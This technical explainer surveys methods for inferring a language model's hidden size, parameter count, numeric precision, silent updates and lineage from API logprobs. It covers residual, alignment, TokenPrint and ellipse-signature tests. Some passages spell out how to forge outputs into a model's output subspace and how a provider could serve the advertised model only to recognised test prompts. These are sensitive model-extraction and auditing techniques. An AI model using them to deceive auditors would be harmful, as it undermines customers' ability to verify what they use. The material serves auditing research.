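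A common rule of thumb puts the parameter count of an ordinary transformer at about 10 × L × d², where L is the number of layers and d is the hidden size. The count grows with d² because each layer consists mostly of a few matrices whose sides are d or a fixed multiple of d. With 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, the rule gives about 5.4 billion parameters.

The factor of 10 is approximate. Ellis and colleagues use a more detailed formula. For a model with the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, it gives 2.5d² parameters per layer for attention (which combines information from different tokens) and 10.5d² for the feed-forward part (which processes each token separately). The total is 13d² per layer, or 7.0 billion parameters over 32 layers. The matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back add another billion, with a vocabulary of about 128,000.

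Uncertainty about the hidden size affects the parameter estimate less than uncertainty about the number of layers, which can't be inferred from the output subspace. Changing the hidden size from 4,096 to 4,608 raises the estimate from 5.4 billion to 6.8 billion. With the hidden size kept at 4,096, the estimate is 2.7 billion for 16 layers and 8.1 billion for 48, the smallest and largest numbers of layers among the open models that Ellis and colleagues tested.

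Ellis and colleagues therefore estimate the depth L from how long an API takes to respond. For a long prompt of ℓ tokens, they model the time as βLℓ²d + α. They work out α and β by timing open models whose L and d they know. They then time the hidden model on prompts of various lengths and solve for L.

For this they need d, the hidden size. They set out to measure it on APIs that no longer offer a logit bias or a list of top tokens, and return only the logprob of the token the model chose. They wrote prompts that mix scripts and symbols, so that the model would spread its probability over many tokens, and sampled up to a million answers to each of 20,000 such prompts. They then kept a set of prompts and tokens for which they had every logprob, and looked for the drop in that smaller matrix.

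Estimates of the hidden size of 32 open models were off by 23% on average, and four were exact. The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues had paid $1 to find ada's exact hidden size. Even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the correct hidden size, their estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and often by more than 100% for smaller ones.

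Hidden size is a poor guide to the parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has several alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but not the hidden size. Suppose the 32-layer model with the proportions of Llama 3 8B had eight experts per layer and used two for each token. Its hidden size would still be 4,096, but by the formula above, its layers would have 46 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and would use 12.6 billion of them for any one token.

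Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-3.5-turbo could be a mixture-of-experts model, so they estimate only its active parameters, those that process a given token. But even this number depends on how many experts the model uses at once, as the jump from 7 to 12.6 billion shows.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's total parameter count directly from what it has memorised. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, on the principle that a model must store in its weights any fact it cannot work out. He calibrated the test on 93 open models of known size. For mixture-of-experts models, the scores followed total parameter count more closely than active parameter count (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), so the test is sensitive to the experts that a measurement of hidden size misses.

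It is also much less precise. Li's 90% interval extends about a factor of three in either direction, and a model that refuses to answer some questions will seem smaller than it is. The gap between 7 and 46 billion parameters is about the smallest such a test could be expected to detect. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses models' recall of well-known texts in a similar way, but only to put lower bounds on their size.

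## Tracing an output to a Pythia checkpoint and detecting silent updates

Someone with a complete set of logprobs and a list of models that might have produced it can measure how far the output lies from each model's output subspace. Repeating the measurement on one API over time shows whether the provider has changed the model's final layer.

### The residual test

For each candidate model, the investigator needs a matrix L whose columns span the candidate's output subspace. If the weights are public, she can centre the columns of W and use those. For a closed model, she collects d linearly independent outputs through the API. She then looks for the list of coefficients x that brings Lx as close as possible to the centred output ℓ, which means minimising

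‖Lx − ℓ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences over all tokens. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Whatever difference remains at the best x is the residual, and its length is the perpendicular distance from the output to the subspace. The model that produced the output leaves a residual of zero, apart from rounding errors.

The four-token model and its altered version, in which the last row of W is (2, −1.1) instead of (2, −1), can serve as two candidates. With h = (1, 2) in both cases, the residuals are:

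| Source of the output | Residual against the original | Residual against the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.079 |
| Altered model | 0.082 | 0 |

The wrong candidate misses by about 3.5% of the output's length, which is easy to detect when the right one misses by nothing.

The investigator still does not need to know the prompt, but she needs many logprobs from the same output. Almost any candidate with hidden size d can fit any d + 1 of them perfectly, so only the logprobs beyond that number can rule a candidate out. The five or twenty that an API typically returns would fit every large model on her list. She can identify the source only if it is on her list; otherwise, she can conclude at most that none of the candidates fits.

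### The Pythia experiment

Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on the Pythia models, which have published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. They took an output from the 70-million-parameter model at training step 120,000 and computed its residual against various Pythia checkpoints. Only the step-120,000 checkpoint fit the output. Residuals were high for the checkpoints just before and after it and for those of similar models.

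Neighbouring checkpoints are much harder to tell apart than models from different companies, because they share an architecture, a random starting point and most of their training. But every training step compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each token's row of W according to the error in its probability. Since softmax gives every token some probability, nearly every row changes a little, and so does the subspace.

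The published residuals are for a single output of a very small open-weights model, so they show that the method works in principle but don't give an error rate for commercial APIs. Later work found similar results with other signatures. Finlayson and colleagues used the ellipse signature to distinguish Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint, and token rankings are sensitive to a single training step.

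The test has limited use in disputes over who owns a fine-tuned copy, because a match identifies only the final layer, and a little fine-tuning of that layer destroys the match.

### Four patterns of change

Providers often change models that are already in use. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that customers may then receive a different model from the one named in the provider's compliance documents, so published evaluations may no longer apply to the model they use.

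A customer who has stored a model's output subspace and its logits for a fixed prompt can check both again later. Finlayson and colleagues describe four possible results. The last column of the table adds other causes that would produce each result.

| Logits for the fixed prompt | Output subspace | Explanation given by Finlayson and colleagues | Other causes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update | An update that the provider hides from test prompts |
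| Changed | Unchanged | New hidden prompt, or partial fine-tuning | Earlier layers stored at lower precision, new hardware |
| Changed | Low-rank change | LoRA update | Edits to a few tokens' rows of W, a permanent logit bias |
| Changed | Wholly changed | Full fine-tuning | A different model, or W stored at lower precision |

If neither measurement changes, the result applies only to the prompts the customer sent. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could recognise likely test prompts, answer them with the advertised model, and send all other traffic to a cheaper one.

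If the logits change but the subspace does not, W is almost certainly the same and the hidden vector h has changed. Either a new hidden prompt or fine-tuning that leaves the final layer unchanged would do this. Collecting more outputs for the residual test can't distinguish the two, because both affect the output only through h. The customer could try to reconstruct the hidden prompt from the logprobs, as Morris and colleagues did, but that is a separate and less reliable method.

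LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with little compute by freezing the original matrices and training a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. If it is applied to the final layer, W becomes W + AB, where A has only r columns and B only r rows, with r often as low as 8. Finlayson and colleagues suggest detecting such an update by collecting d outputs before it and d after it, then searching for matrices that explain both sets with a correction of this form. They did not demonstrate the test because they had no efficient way to do the search, which they left to future work.

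The number of dimensions the residuals span may be an easier sign to look for. After the update, every output has the form Wh + A(Bh). The first term lies in the old subspace, so the residual comes entirely from the r columns of A. The residuals therefore span at most r dimensions, however many new outputs the customer collects, whereas after full fine-tuning they could span up to d. With r = 8, a few dozen complete outputs should be enough to see the difference if rounding errors are small compared with the update.

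Even then, changes other than LoRA could be the cause. Changing the rows of W for five tokens alters W by a matrix of rank at most 5. A provider that permanently lowers the logits of forbidden words adds the same vector to every output, so the residuals span one dimension.

LoRA may also leave the subspace unchanged, because developers often apply it only to earlier layers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, for example, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used LoRA only on the attention layers to build slightly altered models for testing. An update of that kind would change the logits but not the subspace, so the customer could not tell it from a new hidden prompt.

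A wholly changed subspace can result from full fine-tuning or from replacing the model with another that has the same vocabulary. Light fine-tuning should leave small residuals, so their size is a clue, but Finlayson and colleagues give no scale for judging it. A new hidden size would be much clearer evidence of a different model, because ordinary fine-tuning does not change it.

### How a change of hardware can look like an update

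A provider can change a model's outputs without changing its weights, by switching to different graphics processors (GPUs) or different software for running the model. These add numbers in different orders, and because computers round the result of almost every arithmetic operation, a different order can give a slightly different total. The discrepancies grow as they pass through the model's layers.

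In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, running identical weights on three systems.

| Program running the model | Attention software | GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 |
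| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 |

A customer who saw the first line one week and the third line the next would reasonably suspect a new model, because the answer changed from "No" to "Yes".

Changing how attention is computed can shift a model's logits as much as a real change to the weights. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two ways of computing attention in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many providers use to save time and memory. Switching between them moved the most affected logit by 2.08 on average and changed the top token on 8.0% of prompts. In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), the two methods agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit. Rounding all the linear-layer weights of a 28-layer model to 8 bits, a shortcut a customer might want to detect, moved the most affected logit by about 1.

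Checking the subspace partly protects against such false alarms. Rounding in the earlier layers changes only h, not the subspace, so switching to a new GPU should look much more like adding a hidden prompt than like full fine-tuning.

Rounding in the final layer pushes outputs off the subspace. BF16 represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so rounding can shift a logit of that size by up to 0.0625. An update that moves the logits by less than this will be difficult to see in any one output.

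Researchers can sometimes identify the hardware a model runs on. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, distinguished between GPUs with 83.9% to 100% accuracy when they had access to the model's weights. Wimbauer and colleagues used only the text of the answers. With randomness switched off, they identified the GPU, the attention software and the program running the model without error, with as few as 113 prompts. With randomness on, their average accuracy fell to between 76% and 80% for the program and was lower for the GPU and attention software.

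An auditor would have trouble using this method to tell new hardware from a new model, because it requires her to already know which model is running. It also requires running that model on every candidate system in advance, so it can't be used on closed models.

### Numerical precision from 20 logprobs

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) showed that a handful of logprobs from a single API call can reveal the number format in which a model stores its logits, which makes a change in that format detectable.

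The method relies on the constant c, which is subtracted from every logit in an output to get the logprobs. A logit stored in BF16 must be one of only 65,536 possible values. The software computes c in 32-bit precision, so subtracting it produces logprobs that are not BF16 values. If adding a single number to all 20 logprobs in an output turns every one into a BF16 value, the logits were almost certainly in BF16.

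In one of Zhang, Rando and colleagues' examples, three of the logprobs are about −1.01240, −2.37177 and −2.82881. Adding a constant c = 3.13740 gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, which are all BF16 values, up to tiny rounding errors. To find c, the program tries each possible BF16 value as the first logit. Each choice implies a value of c, and the program discards it if adding c to any other logprob doesn't give a BF16 value. The search takes milliseconds. The program tries the coarsest formats first and reports FP32 if none fits.

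| Model | Detected format of the logits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | FP32 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | BF16 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | BF16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | FP32 |

The researchers used 100 prompts per model, and at least 97% of them gave the format in the table. In the exceptions, the logprobs happened to fit another grid as well. For example, whole-number logits like the four-token model's 1, 2, 3 and 0 fit every common format, and they still fit perfectly if 1 is added to each. When the researchers tested a model whose logits they had rounded themselves, they mistook one 8-bit format for another in 11% of cases.

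The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 results, because the program reports FP32 whenever nothing else fits. If a provider stored its logits in BF16 and then rescaled them in 32-bit arithmetic, the program would report FP32. None of the providers has confirmed the results. The results concern only the logits, and a model may use other formats in its earlier layers.

This method does not rely on the softmax bottleneck, so it would work equally well on a model whose hidden size was larger than its vocabulary. It needs 20 logprobs, while the residual test needs thousands. A customer could use it to notice that a provider had switched its logits from FP32 to BF16, which would help explain a change she had already detected another way.

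### Tracking logprobs over time

Mapping a subspace is too expensive for most customers, and few APIs would allow it. A simpler way to detect that a model has changed is to send the same prompt repeatedly and monitor a few logprobs, which Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking. They send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with the logprobs of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them.

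Hardware noise makes even an unchanged model's logprobs vary slightly between requests. The researchers therefore average each token's logprob over several requests before and after a suspected change, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To test whether this difference is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the requests between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one.

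They compared this with two methods that use only text. One measures the model's accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The other, from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), is a statistical test of whether two samples of written answers come from the same distribution. The test set, TinyChange, contained 290 variants of five open models, which the researchers made by fine-tuning the models, pruning them (setting some weights to zero) or adding random noise.

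Many of the same researchers also tested B3IT, a method that needs no logprobs (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). The table gives the cost of hourly monitoring at the prices they assumed for GPT-4.1. The last column is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Tested in | Information used | Cost per year | Detection score |
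|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 2025 | Logprobs of one token | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Algebra questions | 2025 | Text | $332 | 0.878 |
| Model equality testing | 2025 | Text | $146 | 0.670 |
| B3IT | 2026 | One token of text | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model equality testing, without randomness | 2026 | Text | $67 | 0.88 |

The 2025 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 tests used nine models and a wider range of changes. Still, the last row suggests that the 2025 comparison, in which logprob tracking was about 1,000 times cheaper than its rivals, underrated model equality testing. Without randomness, model equality testing did much better and cost less than half as much, though logprob tracking would still be nearly 500 times cheaper.

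Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect with every method. On one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

Text contains much less information about the model that produced it than logprobs do. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their 8-bit versions, and accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

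### Changes on real APIs

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 model endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, and 34 of these affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none among the 19 endpoints they tracked at OpenAI.

These figures provide little information about small updates. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if the average logprob moved by more than 1 and the shift was far larger than the endpoint's usual variation. One step of fine-tuning would change the logprobs far too little to count. Even rounding a model's weights to 8 bits would probably go undetected if it moves the most affected logit by only about 1.

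No provider confirmed any of the 37. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said that it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Logprob tracking cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 may not have involved a change to the weights. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause. Their argument has some merit, because the 2025 infrastructure bugs they cite at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

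Logprob tracking also works only if the provider returns logprobs, and most do not. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, did.

B3IT avoids this problem by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, even after a small change to its weights. When two tokens are tied, hardware noise makes the output vary between them. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

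Exact ties would almost never occur if logits had unlimited precision, but coarse number formats make them common. For the World Cup question, "Yes" and "No" had equal probabilities on one of the three systems. The tie disappeared on the other two, so new hardware can trigger B3IT's alarm.

To find such prompts, Chauvin and colleagues sent random short prompts three times each and kept those that produced different answers. After trying 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints, they found at least one such prompt on 73% of the endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified 8 lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters.

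After such a change, the old ties are usually gone and the search must start over. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no new search because it sends every endpoint the same fixed set of ordinary prompts and adds up the evidence as it arrives.

A fixed prompt is also easier for a provider to recognise, so a provider that wanted to hide an update could store the old logprobs for "x" and keep returning them. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because a customer who tried a different prompt might notice the inconsistency. Providers can also block very short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter to set the maximum output length to at least 16 tokens. If the model used all 16, the cost of hourly tracking would rise from $0.14 to about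 $1.70 a year.

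## Testing whether a fine-tuned model derives from another

A developer who suspects a company of selling a stolen copy of her model has a harder task than a customer watching for silent updates, because a thief has a reason to alter the copy. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, propose two tests. The developer keeps her final-layer matrix W as a reference and queries the suspect model through its API, without seeing its weights. Yang and Wu assume that the thief may have fine-tuned the copy with LoRA or a similar method that needs little compute. They revised the paper in December 2025 and published it in March 2026 as *Unveiling Hidden Model Fingerprints in API-protected LLMs*.

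### Compatibility and alignment

The compatibility test runs the residual test on the suspect's outputs, using the subspace defined by the owner's W. If the outputs lie within a small tolerance of that subspace, Yang and Wu conclude that the suspect probably derives from the owner's model.

The alignment test is meant for copies with a fine-tuned final layer. The owner starts with the columns of W and checks the suspect's outputs one at a time. Whenever an output is not within the tolerance of a weighted sum of her current columns, she adds it as a new column and increases a count by one. The final count is the number of dimensions the suspect's outputs add to her subspace. A LoRA update of rank r can add at most r dimensions, while an unrelated model should add one with almost every output until the count reaches its hidden size. Yang and Wu treat a count far below the hidden size as evidence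 of copying but give no numerical cutoff.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Yang and Wu left out the step of adding columns. The procedure as written would count every output outside the subspace, so 300 outputs from a copy with an altered final layer would give a count of about 300. The counts they reported in 2024 are far lower and agree with the corrected procedure, so the mistake was probably only in the write-up.

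Both tests use complete outputs, with a value for every token in the vocabulary. An API that returns all the logits or probabilities gives a complete output in each call. If the API accepts a logit bias but returns only the top five probabilities, the owner can use the reference-token method. If it returns only the top probability, she can use the bias to raise one token at a time to the top, then apply the formula for filling every place with a new token. This carries the same risk of rounding errors at large biases.

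Yang and Wu ran their experiments on Gemma, an open model from Google with a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Getting one complete output takes 64,000 calls if each call returns the top five probabilities, or 256,000 if it returns only the top one. The 300 outputs they used would therefore take 19 million or 77 million calls. An owner could reduce the 19 million calls to fewer than 200,000 by checking only about 2,500 tokens and deleting the other rows of W.

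### Frozen and altered final layers

A fine-tuned copy can be recognised by its subspace if fine-tuning left W frozen. Ordinary training changes W at every step, which is why an output in the Pythia experiment failed the residual test even against neighbouring checkpoints of the same model.

Suppose a thief fine-tunes only the earlier layers of the four-token model, so that the prompt that used to give h = (1, 2) now gives (2, 0.5). The logits change from 1, 2, 3 and 0 to 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and token 4 goes from least likely to most likely. The logits of tokens 2 and 4 still add up to twice the logit of token 1, as they do for any h. The model behaves quite differently, but its output subspace is the same.

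Now suppose the thief also changes the last row of W from (2, −1) to (2, −1.1), which breaks the rule. The change affects only the logit of token 4, so all the altered model's outputs lie in the space spanned by the two original columns and one extra vector. The owner counts one new dimension, however many outputs she collects.

The same reasoning applies to full-size models. If LoRA changes W to W + AB, the altered model gives the same logits as the original for every hidden vector h with Bh = 0. These vectors form a subspace of at least d − r dimensions. After a LoRA update of rank 64 to Gemma's final layer, the old and new subspaces would still share at least 1,984 of their 2,048 dimensions. A typical output fails the exact test because it has some component in the remaining 64 dimensions.

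Counting shared dimensions is only one way to compare subspaces. Another is to measure the angles between them. For two planes through the origin, the smaller angle is between the two closest directions, one from each plane, and the larger angle is between the directions perpendicular to those. The table compares four suspects with the original four-token model, using logits. (Centred logprobs over four tokens have only three dimensions, which is too few to separate these cases by counting.)

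| Suspect | Rows of W | New dimensions | Angles with the original plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer frozen | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) | 0 | 0° and 0° |
| One row changed | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1.1) | 1 | 0° and 1.4° |
| Two rows changed by 1% | (1.01, 0), (0, 0.99), (1, 1), (2, −1) | 2 | Both under 0.4° |
| Unrelated model | (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) | 2 | 34° and 65° |

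A model with two very slightly altered rows adds as many new dimensions as an unrelated model, although the two are easy to distinguish by their angles. The alignment test therefore suits LoRA, which confines its changes to a few directions, much better than full fine-tuning, which can make small changes in all of them.

### Results on Gemma

Yang and Wu fine-tuned either the attention layers or the final layer of Gemma, using LoRA at ranks 16, 32 and 64. They used the datasets SAMSum (summaries of dialogues) and Alpaca (instructions with answers), and set the tolerance to 1 throughout. The table gives their results for an API that returns full logits.

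| Suspect | Average distance from Gemma's subspace | New dimensions from 300 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.00008 | 0 |
| LoRA on attention layers (six models) | 0.00007 to 0.00011 | 0 |
| LoRA on final layer, SAMSum | 690,000 to 760,000 | 10, 11 and 10 |
| LoRA on final layer, Alpaca | 670,000 to 690,000 | 15, 20 and 21 |
| "Gemma-2" | 550,000 | 300 |

The exact test separates frozen final layers from altered ones so clearly that almost any tolerance would give the same results. When the owner sees probabilities instead of logits, every count except the last rises by about one, because centring an output adds a constant that no combination of W's columns can produce. She could avoid this by centring W too. QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the frozen weights, gave similar counts, between 8 and 23 for altered final layers.

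The large distances are probably squared distances. An unsquared distance of 550,000 over 256,000 tokens would mean a typical error of about 1,090 per logit, far larger than ordinary logits, whereas a squared distance of 550,000 means a typical error of about 1.5. Either way, the copies with altered final layers are farther from Gemma's subspace than "Gemma-2" is, so they can be identified as relatives only by the count.

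All the counts for altered final layers are at or below the LoRA rank, as the algebra requires, and most are well below it. The revised paper says they grow systematically with rank, but on SAMSum they hardly change. The counts fit the 2024 explanation better, which is that fine-tuning on a narrow task needs only a few directions, however many LoRA makes available.

Each of the 300 outputs from "Gemma-2" added a dimension. With 3,000 outputs, the number of added dimensions reached 2,052, slightly more than Gemma's hidden size should allow. Yang and Wu attribute the excess to numerical error. They could not tell whether the model was an extensively fine-tuned Gemma or one trained from scratch. The name may also be misleading, because Google's smallest Gemma 2 model has a hidden size of 2,304. Yang and Wu describe a new version with Gemma's structure and a novel training method, which sounds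 more like Gemma 1.1, Google's update of the original chat models. If so, their main example of a mismatch may well be closely related to Gemma.

They also compared five models from the Llama family with the same architecture, and each model's outputs fitted only its own final layer. This is good evidence that the compatibility test can identify individual models. But if any of the five was fine-tuned from another, the test would have missed a derivative that the original model's owner might be looking for.

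### What a match or a mismatch implies

A match shows that two models share a final-layer subspace, but not that either came from the other. If two companies each downloaded Gemma and fine-tuned only its attention layers, each company's model would pass the other's compatibility test, although neither copied the other. An owner therefore needs separate evidence that W originated with her, such as dated checkpoints from its training. She also has to consider whether someone copied the signature on purpose.

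A low count in the alignment test has the same limitation. If both companies apply LoRA updates of rank 16 to Gemma's final layer, their two matrices differ by a matrix of rank at most 32. Each company would then count at most 32 new dimensions in the other's outputs and might wrongly conclude that the other had stolen its model.

A mismatch is even weaker evidence about ancestry. Finlayson and colleagues call the subspace test one-sided because a provider could slightly fine-tune a copied model to avoid detection. The alignment test makes this harder only if the provider uses a low-rank method. With a tolerance of 1 and Gemma's vocabulary, an output counts as outside the subspace if its logits are off by a typical amount of 0.002. Tiny changes to W in every direction could shift the logits by somewhat more than that, so most of the 300 outputs would count as new dimensions, though users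 would be unlikely to notice the changes.

Measuring angles might catch such a thief, since evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves weights close to where they started. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that once a model has converged in pretraining, the direction of its parameter vector barely changes under further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AWM* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares weight matrices after correcting for attempts to disguise them, and correctly classified all of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. However, both methods need the suspect model's weights, which a company accused of theft is unlikely to hand over. An owner with only API access could divide each output's residual by the output's length to roughly measure the angle, but Yang and Wu do not report this ratio.

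### TokenPrint and lineage

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) look for broad family resemblance, which does not depend on an intact W. They give every model the same 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and list the 20 tokens each model ranks as most likely to come next. For each prompt, they divide the number of tokens that two models' lists share by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Two lists of 20 with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The similarity of two models is their average score over all the prompts.

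The main version of TokenPrint needs the model's weights because it multiplies a hidden vector from near the end of the network by the unembedding matrix. Another version needs only the identities of the top tokens in the final output, without probabilities or logit bias. On 32 open models, this version scored a pair from the same lineage group higher than a pair from different groups 90% of the time, compared with 86% for the main version. With only the top five tokens, the figure was 87%.

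The average similarities below come from the main version.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same lineage group, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Pythia models of different sizes have the highest average score. They were trained on the same text but share no weights, so a high score is poor evidence that anyone copied weights. GPT-2 and OPT, which different companies trained on overlapping web text, score 0.40, about the same as the average for a fine-tuned model and its base. The three fine-tuned pairs range from 0.29 to 0.57, and the lowest is not far above the average for unrelated models.

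Wu and colleagues prove that if copied weights and shared training data can produce the same measured outputs, no score based on those outputs can distinguish the two cases. They present this as a limit on every behavioural test. However, the output subspace practically never meets this condition, because two separate runs trained on the same data do not arrive at the same W. A subspace match is therefore much stronger evidence of shared weights than a high TokenPrint score.

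TokenPrint's advantage is that it can find a model's relatives after heavy fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues tested it on five models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. Among 33 candidates, TokenPrint ranked the true base first for one model and second for the other four, usually behind a close relative such as the base's chat version. The true base it ranked first was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and guessing from the tokenizer and number of parameters would have chosen the wrong model.

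The method always ranks some candidate first, even if the true base model is not on the list. When Wu and colleagues removed the true base, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. They recommend using the method to narrow down candidates and warn against treating a score as proof of a model's history.

Even the API version requires access that many commercial services don't offer. DeepSeek's API returned no logprobs for DeepSeek-V3 and wrapped every prompt in a chat format, so Wu and colleagues had to sample 24 first tokens per prompt and compare the most common answers. As a group, the models fine-tuned on R1's outputs did not resemble DeepSeek-V3 significantly more than the other models did (p = 0.13).

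## The ellipse signature and the cost of forging it

All the tests so far work best when nobody has tried to fake an output, because a linear signature is easy to forge. Anyone who has collected d independent outputs from a model knows its output subspace and can move any other output into it. The forger starts with the centred logprobs she wants to attribute to the model, which she can invent or take from another model. She then finds the nearest point in the subspace with the same least-squares calculation as in the residual test. She keeps that point and discards the residual an investigator would measure, so the forged output passes the test.

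Suppose she wants to make it look as if the four-token model produced the centred logprobs (−2, 3, 0, −1), which make token 2 by far the most likely. Genuine outputs satisfy logprob₂ + logprob₄ = 2 × logprob₁, but in hers the left side is 2 and the right side is −4. The nearest point in the subspace, (0, 2, 0, −2), satisfies the rule and still makes token 2 the most likely. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, the outputs she needs to learn the subspace would have cost about $500 at early 2024 prices.

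### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Normalisation imposes a stricter constraint that is much harder to learn. In an appendix to a 2024 paper, Carlini and colleagues showed that a model's logits lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, inside the output subspace. The ellipsoid determines W up to a rotation or reflection, so they used it to extract weights from the small model Pythia-14M. Finlayson and colleagues turned the constraint into a signature in a 2025 paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

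In models that use RMSNorm, the normalisation step replaces a vector x with

x / √(ε + mean of the xᵢ²),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from the effect of ε, the result always has length √d, so all normalised vectors lie on a sphere. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned number γᵢ, and some models also add a learned bias βᵢ. Finally, it multiplies the vector by W. These steps stretch, rotate and shift the sphere, which makes it an ellipsoid. (With LayerNorm, the sphere has one dimension fewer, but the argument is otherwise the same.)

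Earlier examples let the four-token model's hidden vector have any length. Suppose now that the model scales every hidden vector to length √5, the length of (1, 2). The hidden vectors then lie on the circle h₁² + h₂² = 5. The logits of tokens 3 and 2 differ by h₁, and those of tokens 3 and 1 differ by h₂, so every genuine output satisfies

(logprob₃ − logprob₂)² + (logprob₃ − logprob₁)² = 5.

For h = (1, 2), this is 1 + 4 = 5. If y₁ and y₂ are the centred logprobs of tokens 1 and 2, the same rule becomes 25y₁² + 6y₁y₂ + y₂² = 5, the equation of an ellipse. In the plane of the model's outputs, this ellipse is about 3.6 times as long as it is wide.

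The forged output (0, 2, 0, −2) gives 4 instead of 5, so it fails. Mixing genuine outputs does not work either. The average of the outputs for h = (1, 2) and h = (2, 1) lies in the subspace but gives 4.5, because the midpoint between two points on an ellipse falls inside the ellipse.

### The distance test

To test an output from a full-size model, the verifier works backwards through the final layer. She solves for the hidden vector, subtracts β, divides by γ, and measures the length of the result in units that make the sphere's radius 1. Finlayson and colleagues define the distance to the ellipse as the difference between this length and 1. A genuine output has a distance of almost zero. The forged output above has the hidden vector (−2, 0), which gives a length of 2/√5, or about 0.894, so its distance is about 0.106.

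The verifier needs W, γ and β, but not the prompt or the earlier layers. One complete output is enough. She can also use slightly fewer logprobs than the residual test requires, because d + 1 of them normally determine the hidden vector, and she can then check its length. In the four-token model, the logprobs of tokens 1, 2 and 3 are enough.

The ellipse adds only one equation to the thousands of linear rules, so it prevents few additional accidental matches. It does protect against deliberate matches, because a forger can't easily work out the equation.

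Finlayson and colleagues tested the signature on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss 20B, along with the second-to-last training checkpoint of Olmo 2. Ordinary outputs from these models would fail each other's linear tests, so those tests alone would tell the models apart. To test the ellipse separately, the researchers first copied the linear signature. For each output and each target model, they found the point in the target's subspace that best reproduced the original probabilities on the tokens all the models shared. They then measured this point's distance from the target's ellipse.

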